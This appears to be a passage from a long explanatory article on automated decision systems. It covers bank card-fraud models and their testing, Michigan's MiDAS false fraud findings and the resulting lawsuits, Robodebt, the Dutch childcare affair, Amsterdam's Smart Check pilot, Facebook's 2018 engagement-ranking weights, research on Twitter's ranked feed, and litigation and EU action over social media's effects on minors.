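Retraining can deal with that sort of drift fairly well. Criminals are harder to deal with because they react to the defences. They can try small payments, see which ones get through and adjust. In UK remote-purchase fraud, the average loss per case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, while the number of cases more than doubled. UK Finance attributes the fall in value to extra identity checks. The EBA and ECB suggest that criminals may keep card frauds small partly to avoid detection or those checks. A model trained when criminals mostly used stolen cards to buy expensive goods would have missed many of the later cases.

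This makes past performance a weaker guide here than in flying. Ice doesn't change its behaviour after an aircraft gets better probes.

### How banks test and supervise the models

Before a new model makes any decisions, a bank can run it beside the live one. Both score the same payments, but only the old model's scores affect which are approved. Weeks later, when customers have reported most of the fraud, staff compare how much each model would have caught with the same number of false positives. The comparison is incomplete where the new model would have approved a payment that the old one declined, since nobody knows whether that payment would have turned out to be fraud. So the bank may let the new model decide a small, random share of payments before switching over.

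After the switch, staff watch measures that are available immediately, such as the share of payments flagged, the spread of scores and any missing data, because confirming fraud can take months. If a model that normally flags 0.6% of payments suddenly flags 3%, either an attack is under way or the model has a problem, and staff should investigate in both cases.

People also review some borderline payments, but there are far too many flags for them to review them all. At five minutes each, the 5,895 flags in the example above would take about 490 hours to review, and people in the euro area make a million card payments in less than six minutes. Customers therefore do most of the reviewing, by confirming or rejecting payments on their phones.

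As with trading software, no regulator has to approve a fraud model before a bank uses it. Supervisors instead examine how banks manage their models. US regulators issued guidance on this in 2011, and others followed their approach. Since May 2024, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has expected some banks to keep a list of all their models, rank them by risk, and have people independent of the developers validate them. This applies to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud.

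European rules normally require banks to check a customer's identity in two ways for an online payment, but banks can skip this for payments up to €500 that their analysis rates as low-risk. To use this exemption, they must keep their fraud rate under a limit, which for cards is 0.13% for payments up to €100 and 0.01% for the largest exempt payments. A bank that exceeds its limit for two quarters in a row must stop using the exemption. Aviation has no close equivalent, because accidents are too rare for a quarterly rate to mean much.

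The exemption also provides a rare public test of the scoring. In 2024, fraud made up about 0.08% to 0.09% of the value of the card payments that banks exempted this way. The rate was roughly 0.12% to 0.18% for the other two main groups of online payments without a second check, and 0.091% for remote card payments as a whole, many of which did get the check. The scores seem to pick out safer payments, but only roughly.

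When fraud checks miss a fraudulent card payment, the bank usually refunds the customer. According to UK Finance, banks do this in almost all cases of unauthorised card fraud in Britain. Refunds are less certain in the European Economic Area, where customers bore 38% of card-fraud losses in 2024. Their share ranged by country from 12% to more than 87%.

### Card fraud losses, fraud prevented and wrong declines

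The British figures go back furthest and show the most about what banks stopped:

| UK-issued cards | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud prevented | £986 million | £1,333 million |
| Fraud losses | £618 million | £595 million |
| Cases with a loss | 1.8 million | 3.8 million |
| Average loss per case | £339 | £158 |
| Loss per £100 spent | 8.4p | 5.7p |

Banks stopped 69% of attempted card fraud by value in 2025, up from 61% in 2016. The loss figures are fairly reliable because they count confirmed cases. The prevented amounts are less reliable because banks report what they believe criminals would have taken, and may count repeated attempts on the same card separately. UK Finance is also the banks' trade body, and it uses the figures to argue that technology and telecoms companies should pay more towards fraud prevention.

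Later figures cover cards, cheques and remote banking together. In the first half of 2026, losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 2% to £343.5 million and the number of cases fell by 17%, while banks prevented another £810.5 million in losses, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

Fraudulent card payments in the EEA came to €1.3 billion in 2024, 4% more than in 2023, but fell slightly as a share of card spending, to 0.033%. More recent totals for the euro area include every kind of payment. Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026) reports €1.7 billion of fraud in the first half of 2025, and SigmaLive's *Payment fraud losses surge 16% in Cyprus to €3.7m* reports €1.9 billion in the second half.

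Neither UK Finance nor the European authorities include wrongly declined payments in their fraud statistics, so there is no official figure for one side of the trade-off in the table of thresholds. Europeans made about 20 billion remote card payments in 2024. If banks had wrongly flagged 0.5% of them, 100 million honest payments would have been affected, compared with 17 million card frauds of all kinds that got through. The best-known estimate of wrong declines is for the United States in 2015. Javelin, a research firm that works for the payments industry, put them at $118 billion a year, against $9 billion of actual card fraud. The $118 billion figure overstates the harm, since many of those customers will have paid another way.

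False positives can fall a lot without a new source of data. In 2018 Wedge, Kanter and colleagues at MIT and the bank BBVA tested a model with many more features describing each card's past use. It produced 54% fewer false positives than the bank's existing system on 1.85 million payments that were not used to train it. They also cited an industry estimate that only one flagged payment in five is fraud, close to the 15% in the worked example.

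Some of the most alarming numbers come from companies that sell fraud detection. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two such companies, wrote a foreword to UK Finance's report. BioCatch's data from nine British institutions show a 62% rise in scam attempts in 2025, while the number of scams UK Finance confirmed rose 7%. Both figures could be right if banks stopped far more attempts, but BioCatch has a reason to stress the larger one. *UK Demonstrates Resilience in the Face of Relentless Social Engineering Tactics* comes from FICO, another seller, but takes its card-fraud figures from UK Finance.

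### Chips and two-step checks

Chips also helped reduce losses per £100 by making cards much harder to copy. Losses on counterfeit British cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, though criminals still use copied cards in countries where shops and cash machines read only the magnetic stripe. Losses on remote purchases, where chips offer no protection, hardly changed over the same period and now make up 71% of the total.

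Two-step checks help with those. Within the EEA in 2024, card payments without the check had twice the fraud rate of payments with it. When the shop's payment company was outside the EEA, where the law may not require the check, the rate was about 17 times that of domestic payments. These aren't controlled comparisons, because banks choose which payments to check. Among bank transfers, checked ones have more fraud, probably because banks check the riskier ones.

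No published field experiment separates the effect of the models from other influences. PYMNTS's *Banks Narrow Fraud Technology Divide but Deliver Uneven Results* (2026) reports that smaller American banks and credit unions now have similar kinds of fraud technology but still differ in their losses. Having a model evidently matters less than how well a bank runs it, or which criminals it attracts. The strongest evidence for the models still comes from narrower tests, in which two models score the same payments.

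### When the customer makes the payment

A fraud model mostly estimates whether someone other than the customer is paying. Criminals increasingly evade it by getting the customer to help. Some trick people into reading out the code for a second check, then use it to add the stolen card to a digital wallet on their own phone. FICO warns that they can then spend large sums unchecked.

Other fraudsters persuade the customer to send the money, usually by bank transfer. British losses from these scams rose by 19% in 2025, to £576 million, and by 22% year on year in the first half of 2026. These scams made up 35% of British payment-fraud losses in 2020 and 48% in early 2026. The share varies with the country and the definition of a scam. PYMNTS's *Scams Capture 22.4% of Fraud Dollars as Banks Adjust Defenses* (2026) gives less than half the British figure for early 2026. In the EEA, manipulation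 of the payer accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent transfers in 2024, up from 65% in 2023.

Such payments look normal to a model because the customer logs in from the usual phone and passes every check. In an investment scam, the account may belong to the company the victim means to pay, so no warning about a mismatched name appears. The amounts often start small, and the average romance scam in Britain involves nearly ten payments. UK Finance's *Half Year Fraud Report 2025* (2025) notes that much of the useful evidence is in messages the bank never sees. Some British banks now get live signals from mobile networks to fill part of that gap.

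Generative AI can write the messages, clone a voice or fake a face on a video call. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin say criminals already use it to make impersonation more convincing and to get past identity checks when opening accounts. The consumer group Which? also links the rise in scams to AI. This is plausible, but the British data don't show how much of the increase AI caused, because UK Finance sorts scams by the story the victim was told, not by the tools the criminals used. Yet losses to criminals posing as bank staff or police, where a cloned voice should be especially useful, fell in 2025 to their lowest since 2020, and losses from identity theft on card accounts fell by 12%. The growth was in investment scams, where losses rose by 40% to £221.5 million, and some of those scams began years before the victims reported them.

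A bank tries harder to stop scams when it bears the losses. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of domestic transfer scams, up to £85,000. This makes L in the threshold formula the bank's own loss, which justifies delaying more payments that are probably honest. In the EEA, customers bore about 85% of the losses from transfer fraud in 2024, according to the EBA (2025), so a bank there that counts only its own costs has much less reason to interrupt a payment.

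## Michigan's unemployment system: tens of thousands of false fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided fraud cases without staff at Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency. The agency took wages and tax refunds from people whom MiDAS had wrongly found guilty of fraud, and some of them learned of the finding only after the money was gone.

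The most detailed account of how MiDAS worked is in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants. The court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system was a fixed program that followed "logic trees", branching rules that the agency had supplied.

### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

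MiDAS compared what claimants told the agency with what their employers reported. Some mismatches were about why a job had ended, and others were about pay. Many of the pay mismatches came from the agency's own arithmetic.

Employers reported wages quarterly, but people claim unemployment benefits weekly. When the agency had no weekly figures, it divided the quarter's wages by 13, a practice called income spreading. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* gives the example of Kevin Grifka, who earned $9,407.13 in 2015 before his employer laid him off in early February. Spread over 13 weeks, that came to $723.62 a week, so he appeared to have kept working through February and March while claiming benefits. The calculation moved about $5,800 of his pay into weeks when he said he had no job. Income spreading is accurate only if someone earns the same amount every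 week, and people who claim unemployment benefits have usually just lost a job.

Once MiDAS had found a mismatch, the process ran as follows:

1. MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic messages had 10 days to answer, and people who used the post had 14.
2. If no answer arrived in time, MiDAS found that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also said the mistake was unintentional.
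3. MiDAS sent notices demanding the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.
4. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS demanded payment and then intercepted state and federal tax refunds. If that didn't cover the debt, the agency took part of the person's wages.

The agency posted the questionnaires to an account on its website and sent a generic e-mail telling the claimant to check it. People who had stopped claiming benefits had little reason to log in. Patti Jo Cahoo last collected benefits in June 2013, and her questionnaire appeared in May 2014. A year later the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. She admitted deleting some of the agency's e-mails, but the questionnaire contained no warning that failing to respond would count as fraud.

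A mismatch can mean a record is wrong. Even if the records are right, the claimant may have received too much because of an honest mistake, whereas fraud requires intent. MiDAS could not assess intent, so it treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of it.

### What "93%" measures

The best-known figure about MiDAS, a 93% reversal rate, comes from a 2016 review. The agency re-examined 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without staff and reversed 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). In the terms used for card fraud, the precision of those findings was about 7%. The 93% is a share of the findings reviewed, not of all claimants, and it does not measure how much real fraud MiDAS missed.

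The agency published broader results in August 2017, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). These covered fraud findings that nobody had appealed:

| Findings reviewed | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, first review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Automated, final review | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by MiDAS, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
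| Both groups in the final review | 62,784 | 70% |

Kohl, in *Automated Stategraft*, applies the 93% to more than 60,000 findings, but the rate for that larger group was 70%.

The number of people wrongly accused is less certain because some had more than one case. In May 2017 the agency said its review involved about 40,000 people, and news reports have since said that 40,000 were wrongly accused. The final review covered 49,910 people. If the reversals were spread evenly among them, about 35,000 were wrongly found to have committed fraud.

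The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Income spreading accounted for 72% of the reversals in the group with staff involvement, according to *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The US Labor Department had disallowed the practice, so the agency reversed those findings unless an employer could supply weekly wages. Some of these claimants may have been working, but the agency was right to withdraw the accusations because it had no adequate evidence. The 93% figure therefore measures how many fraud findings were unsupported, not how many people had been paid correctly.

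The 44% reversal rate in cases involving staff suggests that human review does not reliably prevent false fraud findings. The court found that staff could decide these cases using the same logic trees as MiDAS. An employee who must find fraud whenever a questionnaire goes unanswered will repeat the program's mistake. The lower rate may also reflect differences between the cases, since they were not assigned to staff at random.

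### Why the fault lasted

One aim of MiDAS was to eliminate more than 400 jobs, about a third of the agency's workforce, according to Charette in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*. The tender required the system to "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention", as the same federal court noted in a later opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. CSG, a consulting firm, had suggested that an examiner review each decision the software recommended, but it had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

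The number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold, and the agency praised the system for catching fraud it had previously missed. But false accusations also increase the number of fraud findings, so the rise alone didn't show that detection had improved. Findings that nobody appealed looked correct, just as unreported card fraud looks like honest spending.

False findings also brought in money. The state fund that receives penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators used $10 million of it to help balance the budget, according to Michigan Public's *State review*. This income gave Michigan a financial reason not to look for false positives, unlike a bank, which loses fees and goodwill when it declines an honest payment. That doesn't prove officials knowingly kept a faulty system running for the income.

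Appeals could have exposed the problem sooner if more people had been able to make them. Many claimants had moved by the time the letters arrived, and those who phoned rarely got through. The state auditor found that about 90% of more than 260,000 calls went unanswered in one month of 2014. Judges upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), but by April 2015 the backlog of appeals of all kinds had passed 26,000, FOX 17 (2016) reported.

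As early as April 2014, a judge blamed one fraud finding on "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system", according to Government Technology. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had once run the agency, testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, ordered staff to turn off automated fraud decisions around August 2015, after employees told her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. When the Labor Department wrote in September that an automated system was not allowed to make such decisions, she still replied that her staff had found no rule against it.

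### The lawsuits and the $20 million settlement

A first federal lawsuit ended in early 2017 when the agency agreed to suspend collection and review the automated findings. It later said it was refunding $20.8 million. Michigan also banned fraud findings based solely on mismatches identified by a computer, and cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100% of the overpayment.

Claimants who wanted compensation as well as refunds waited much longer. Grant Bauserman, the lead plaintiff in the main state case, had appealed a $19,910 bill on time, but the agency took his tax refund anyway. Three months later it declared the finding void and returned the money. He and others sued in 2015. A state appeals court ruled in 2017 that they had sued too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court revived the case, but only for people whose money the agency had first taken on or after 9 March 2015.

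The same court ruled 4–3 in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process. Two of the dissenting judges thought that only the legislature could create a right to such damages. The third would have kept an older legal test and denied damages in this case under it. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

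Only 3,206 people qualified, less than a tenth of those with false findings. The date limit excluded many, and many others had never paid anything. The settlement repaid the class's losses of about $5.2 million in full. It also divided another $3 million equally among the class, or about $936 each based on the figures in WXYZ's report. Some people received extra for hardship, and the lawyers received about $6.6 million in fees.

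Some of the harm was hard to compensate. A lawyer for the claimants said the agency had intervened in 1,100 bankruptcies, which could prevent people from clearing the debt (Pluta, 2023). Carmelita Colvin, whom the agency had billed for more than $13,000, told Undark that a sheriff's office refused to hire her in 2017 because of the fraud charge. A judge dismissed the charge in early 2020, nearly six years after she received it.

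### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Australia's government made the same arithmetic mistake on a larger scale. Its Robodebt scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had reported while on benefits. People had to disprove any difference, often with payslips several years old, or they received a bill. Charette reported in 2018 that more than 20% of the letters were mistaken or claimed far too much. That estimate proved far too low, because the government conceded in court in 2019 that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Like MiDAS, Robodebt treated an average as evidence and left claimants to disprove it, though it mostly demanded repayment without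 alleging fraud.

The Dutch childcare benefits affair involved both a machine-learning model and harsh rules. From 2013 the tax authority used the model to choose which childcare allowance applications its staff should check, and one input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff could not see why it had selected someone. Officials often reclaimed a whole year's allowance over a small error, such as a missing document, and refused repayment plans to parents they believed had acted deliberately. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. As in Michigan, officials treated faulty paperwork as a sign of fraud. Removing the model would not have prevented most of the harm, which came from repayment rules that people had chosen.

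### The case for automated checks

Benefits agencies have good reasons to use software. According to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, Michigan's agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and auditors had found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. Staff can't compare every claim with wage records by hand, especially in a recession, when claims surge. Money lost to fraud also can't go to people who need it.

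Weak checks proved expensive during the Covid-19 pandemic. Michigan's agency paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, according to *Final audit of unemployment agency finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (Saliby, 2023). Some of the payments went to people who were dead or in prison (Bridge Michigan, 2024). Software is good at comparing claims with death and prison records, and a match is much stronger evidence than an average of quarterly wages. But two people can share a name, so an agency still needs to let the claimant respond before it stops payments.

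The record therefore supports using software to choose which claims to investigate, but gives much less support to letting it decide that someone committed fraud. Even an investigation can harm honest applicants by delaying money they need for rent.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to do this more carefully. Its Smart Check model scored new welfare applications and flagged those that seemed to need investigation. It could not reject an application or accuse anyone of fraud, and a city employee investigated each flagged case. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw examined the project in 2025, with access to the model and test results.

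The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. It chose a type of model that shows how much each input adds to a score, and limited it to 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefit claims. It left out nationality, gender and age. But other inputs can be correlated with nationality, and in tests the first version wrongly flagged immigrants more often than other applicants. The developers greatly reduced the difference by giving some of the past cases more weight in training and others less.

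In 2023 the city tried the revised model on about 1,600 real applications over three months. Smart Check was biased again, but now it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also flagged more applications than the city's caseworkers did without being better at finding real problems.

The training data may be part of the explanation. The city knew the outcome only for people it had chosen to investigate, just as a bank never learns whether many of the payments it declined were honest. New applicants may also have differed from those in the older cases. But with only 1,600 applications, the measured differences between groups could partly have been due to chance.

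Amsterdam ended the project in November 2023. The city had hoped for fewer and fairer investigations, but the pilot delivered neither. The city learned this before the model had assessed everyone, because it had compared the model with its caseworkers on a limited number of applications. Michigan's agency, by contrast, learned MiDAS's error rate only after the system had issued tens of thousands of findings. A council that represents welfare recipients in Amsterdam had objected to Smart Check because it did not want the city to treat people who ask for help as suspects, an objection that better test results would not have answered.

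## Facebook's 2018 ranking change: what happens when a feed is built to raise engagement

Amsterdam could compare Smart Check's flags with what its investigators found, but a social media feed has no such test because nobody can look up which post a user ought to see first. Platforms therefore rank posts largely by predicted *engagement*, meaning user actions such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. In January 2018 Facebook changed how much each action counted, saying it wanted to bring people closer together. Its own researchers later found that the new ranking rewarded angry and divisive posts.

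### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens the app, the software works through four steps:

1. It gathers candidates, such as recent posts from friends, groups and pages the user follows. Many platforms add posts from strangers.
2. Learned models predict how likely the user is to respond to each post in each of several ways.
3. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight that staff have chosen, and adds up the results.
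4. It sorts the posts by score, usually with a few extra rules, such as a limit on consecutive posts from one account.

If p is the predicted probability of a response and w is its weight, a post's score is

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and an emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", has a weight of 5. The user has two new posts, and the company is considering two weights for comments:

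| | Like | Reaction | Comment | Score if a comment counts 5 | Score if a comment counts 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 40% | 10% | 1% | 0.95 | 1.20 |
| Argument about immigration | 10% | 6% | 4% | 0.60 | 1.60 |

With the higher weight, the photo scores (1 × 0.40) + (5 × 0.10) + (30 × 0.01) = 1.20 and drops below the argument. The order flips once a comment counts for more than about 17 likes, even though the posts, the user and the predictions are the same. The formula also scores an insulting comment the same as a kind one, unless staff add a way to distinguish them.

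Facebook's real system was far more complicated, with more than 10,000 variables, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. But it too used learned models to make the predictions. People set the weights, much as they write the rules of a fixed program, and the trouble in 2018 came mainly from those weights.

### The weights Facebook chose

In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (2018), Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, described the aim as making the feed "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation". Nieman Lab reported that he also warned that users would see fewer posts from publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

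Facebook had a commercial motive too, because users had been interacting less with posts. It called its new target *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) published the weights in The Wall Street Journal, using internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
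| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Facebook had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, according to an internal document described by KEYT, a California television station. People cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. However, someone who values comments in general may not value the additional comments that result from giving comments a heavy weight in the ranking.

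### What the researchers found and what Facebook changed

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his most divisive material was spreading furthest. A post about things white people say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many attacking the post or arguing about race. Posts about animals and self-care did poorly. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from political parties in Europe. According to Hagey and Horwitz, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had caused its posts to go from 50% to 80% negative.

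Emoji reactions caused a related problem. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes in 2017. In 2019 its data scientists found that "angry" reactions were much more common on political misinformation, low-quality news and anti-vaccine posts. People can also be angry about accurate news, but the correlation gave Facebook a good reason to stop treating anger as a sign that users wanted similar posts.

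The weights changed slowly:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Facebook cuts all emoji reactions from five likes to four |
| Spring 2020 | It gives health and political posts less credit for the reshares they are likely to attract |
| 2020 | It cuts all reactions to one and a half likes |
| September 2020 | It cuts "angry" to zero and raises "love" and "sad" to two likes |
| August 2021 | It says it will put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts |

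Staff had also tried milder fixes. The internal documents listed by Gizmodo include a launch note on using predicted anger to reduce the influence of angry reactions.

After Facebook cut the ranking weight of the angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, according to *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* (2022). Facebook's data scientists also found that people used the site as much as before.

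The weight on angry reactions can't explain everything. In 2020 users clicked "angry" about 429 million times a week and "like" about 63 billion times. At five points each, angry reactions earned posts about 3% as many points as likes did. They could matter a lot for a post that made most of its readers furious, but they mattered little for the average post. The weights on comments and reshares were much larger, and Facebook was more reluctant to change them. In April 2020, staff proposed that Facebook stop boosting posts that seemed likely to spread through long chains of reshares. According to an internal account of the meeting, Zuckerberg did not want to do this broadly if it would materially reduce MSI.

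Facebook replied, correctly, that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. But its researchers had made a narrower claim, that the ranking rewarded divisive posts and that publishers and parties had responded by making more of them. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, argued that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to deal with this. The leaked documents are also only a selection, which Gizmodo calls fragmented, and they don't fully show what the 2018 change did for users who saw more posts from their friends.

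### Why this was not a malfunction

Comparing incoming and outgoing orders would have exposed the fault in Knight Capital's router, but an equivalent check on Facebook's software would have found nothing wrong. Even if the models had predicted every comment perfectly and the software had applied every weight as specified, the argument about immigration would still have ranked above the holiday photo, and better predictions would only have helped the software find arguments more reliably.

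MCAS also did what its specification required, but a crash made it clear that the specification was wrong. A rise in comments on Facebook instead looked like success, as did the rise in fraud findings in Michigan.

Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. Before 2018, a long comment thread was a reasonable sign that friends valued their conversation. Once long threads made posts more visible, publishers had a reason to write posts that started fights, and a long thread became weaker evidence of a good conversation.

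A company can catch such a failure only by measuring something the formula isn't designed to raise. It can ask users whether a post was worth seeing, count how much misinformation they encounter, or keep a random group on the old ranking for comparison. Facebook's researchers measured such things and found the problem, but the company was slow to act, and the angry reaction kept a positive weight for about three years.

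A serious objection to calling any of this a failure is that people may comment on political arguments because they enjoy them, in which case a feed that shows them more is giving them what they want. Facebook's documents can't settle that, but outside researchers studying Twitter, now called X, asked users directly.

### What Twitter users wanted to see

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Each installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions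 and their own, said whether it was political, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicted engagement. The version it used that April combined ten predictions, including whether the user would reply to a tweet and whether they would spend at least two minutes on it. Code that Twitter published the same month gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

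The table shows the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings vary. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 is a large one.

| Rating | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
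| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side afterwards | +0.08 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

The last two rows bear most directly on the objection. Users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. For politics, then, the ranking that kept people on Twitter longer didn't match what they said they wanted. Milli and colleagues had also expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, on the theory that pleasant feeds bring people back. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and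 anxiety.

The researchers then built a third feed by re-sorting each person's tweets, about 20 in all, by whether the person wanted to see more like them. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Asking people what they want could therefore produce a calmer feed that shows them less from their opponents. A variant that broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility largely avoided this, but it relied partly on the researchers' judgment that hostility was bad.

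The third feed was built from only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter's ranking had already selected, so a platform with millions of posts might do better. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They also had to read every tweet, instead of scrolling past some as they normally could. The comparison covers a single moment, so it cannot show whether the feed has lasting effects on political attitudes.

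### Harm to minors

Parents, state governments and regulators have worried more about whether feeds damage young people's mental health. That evidence is harder to interpret, because most of it concerns social media as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of ranking.

Teenagers who use social media heavily tend to report worse mental health. In 2023 the US Surgeon General warned that adolescents who spent more than three hours a day on it had about twice the risk of symptoms of depression and anxiety. But unhappy teenagers may use social media more, or poverty or trouble at home could cause both. The average link is also weak. In 2019 Orben and Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. A weak average link doesn't rule out serious harm to a minority.

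Better evidence of cause comes from Facebook's early years, when it opened to American colleges one after another. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared students at colleges that already had Facebook with students at those that didn't yet, and in 2022 reported that its arrival had worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. The effect is small but credible, and they suggest it arose because students compared themselves unfavourably with others. Engagement ranking can't have caused it, because Facebook had no ranked feed at the time. Most of the students were also adults.

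Meta's internal research also points to comparison. According to a 2020 presentation, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The company replied that for 11 of the 12 problems it had asked about, teenage girls who struggled with the problem were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt. Neither result proves that Instagram was the cause, since people are often wrong about what affects their mood.

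A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research in 2023 and concluded that it did not support the claim that social media changes adolescent health across the population. The committee accepted that certain uses could harm some children. That conclusion seems fair, but it leaves open whether ranking affects health. To separate the effect of ranking from those of messages, photos, notifications and lost sleep, researchers would have to assign teenagers at random to different feeds and follow their health.

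### American trials and settlements

An American civil jury decides whether a company probably harmed the person suing. It can be right about that person even if the average effect, which epidemiologists usually estimate, is close to zero.

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. Campaigners welcomed the verdict, as they had one in New Mexico the day before (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

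A much larger case ended without a verdict. In August a group of states told a federal jury in Oakland that Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to children, while Meta called its safety practices the best in the industry, according to Law360's *'Profits Won'*. The next week Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, about 8% of its 2025 revenue, to settle claims by 47 states. The main terms include a daily time limit for children, no push notifications during school hours, stronger age checks and limits on displaying "like" counts (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Meta must also control what children see about eating disorders and self-harm. Most of these terms restrict how children use the apps and do not specify what the ranking formula should reward.

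A second Los Angeles trial, with two young plaintiffs, reached jury selection on 28 October. TikTok and YouTube had already settled, Meta followed two days later, and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Because of the settlements, no second jury has weighed the evidence on cause or reached a verdict.

### The European cases

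The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services create. The European Commission, which enforces it against them, can therefore act without proving that a feed made a particular child ill. It issued four preliminary findings about feeds or young users in 2026:

| Date | Company | Preliminary finding |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design, including infinite scroll |
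| April | Meta | Too little done to keep children under 13 off Instagram and Facebook |
| 10 July | Meta | Addictive design of Instagram and Facebook, including their personalised recommendations |
| 6 November | TikTok | A feed that can draw users into "rabbit holes" of similar, harmful videos |

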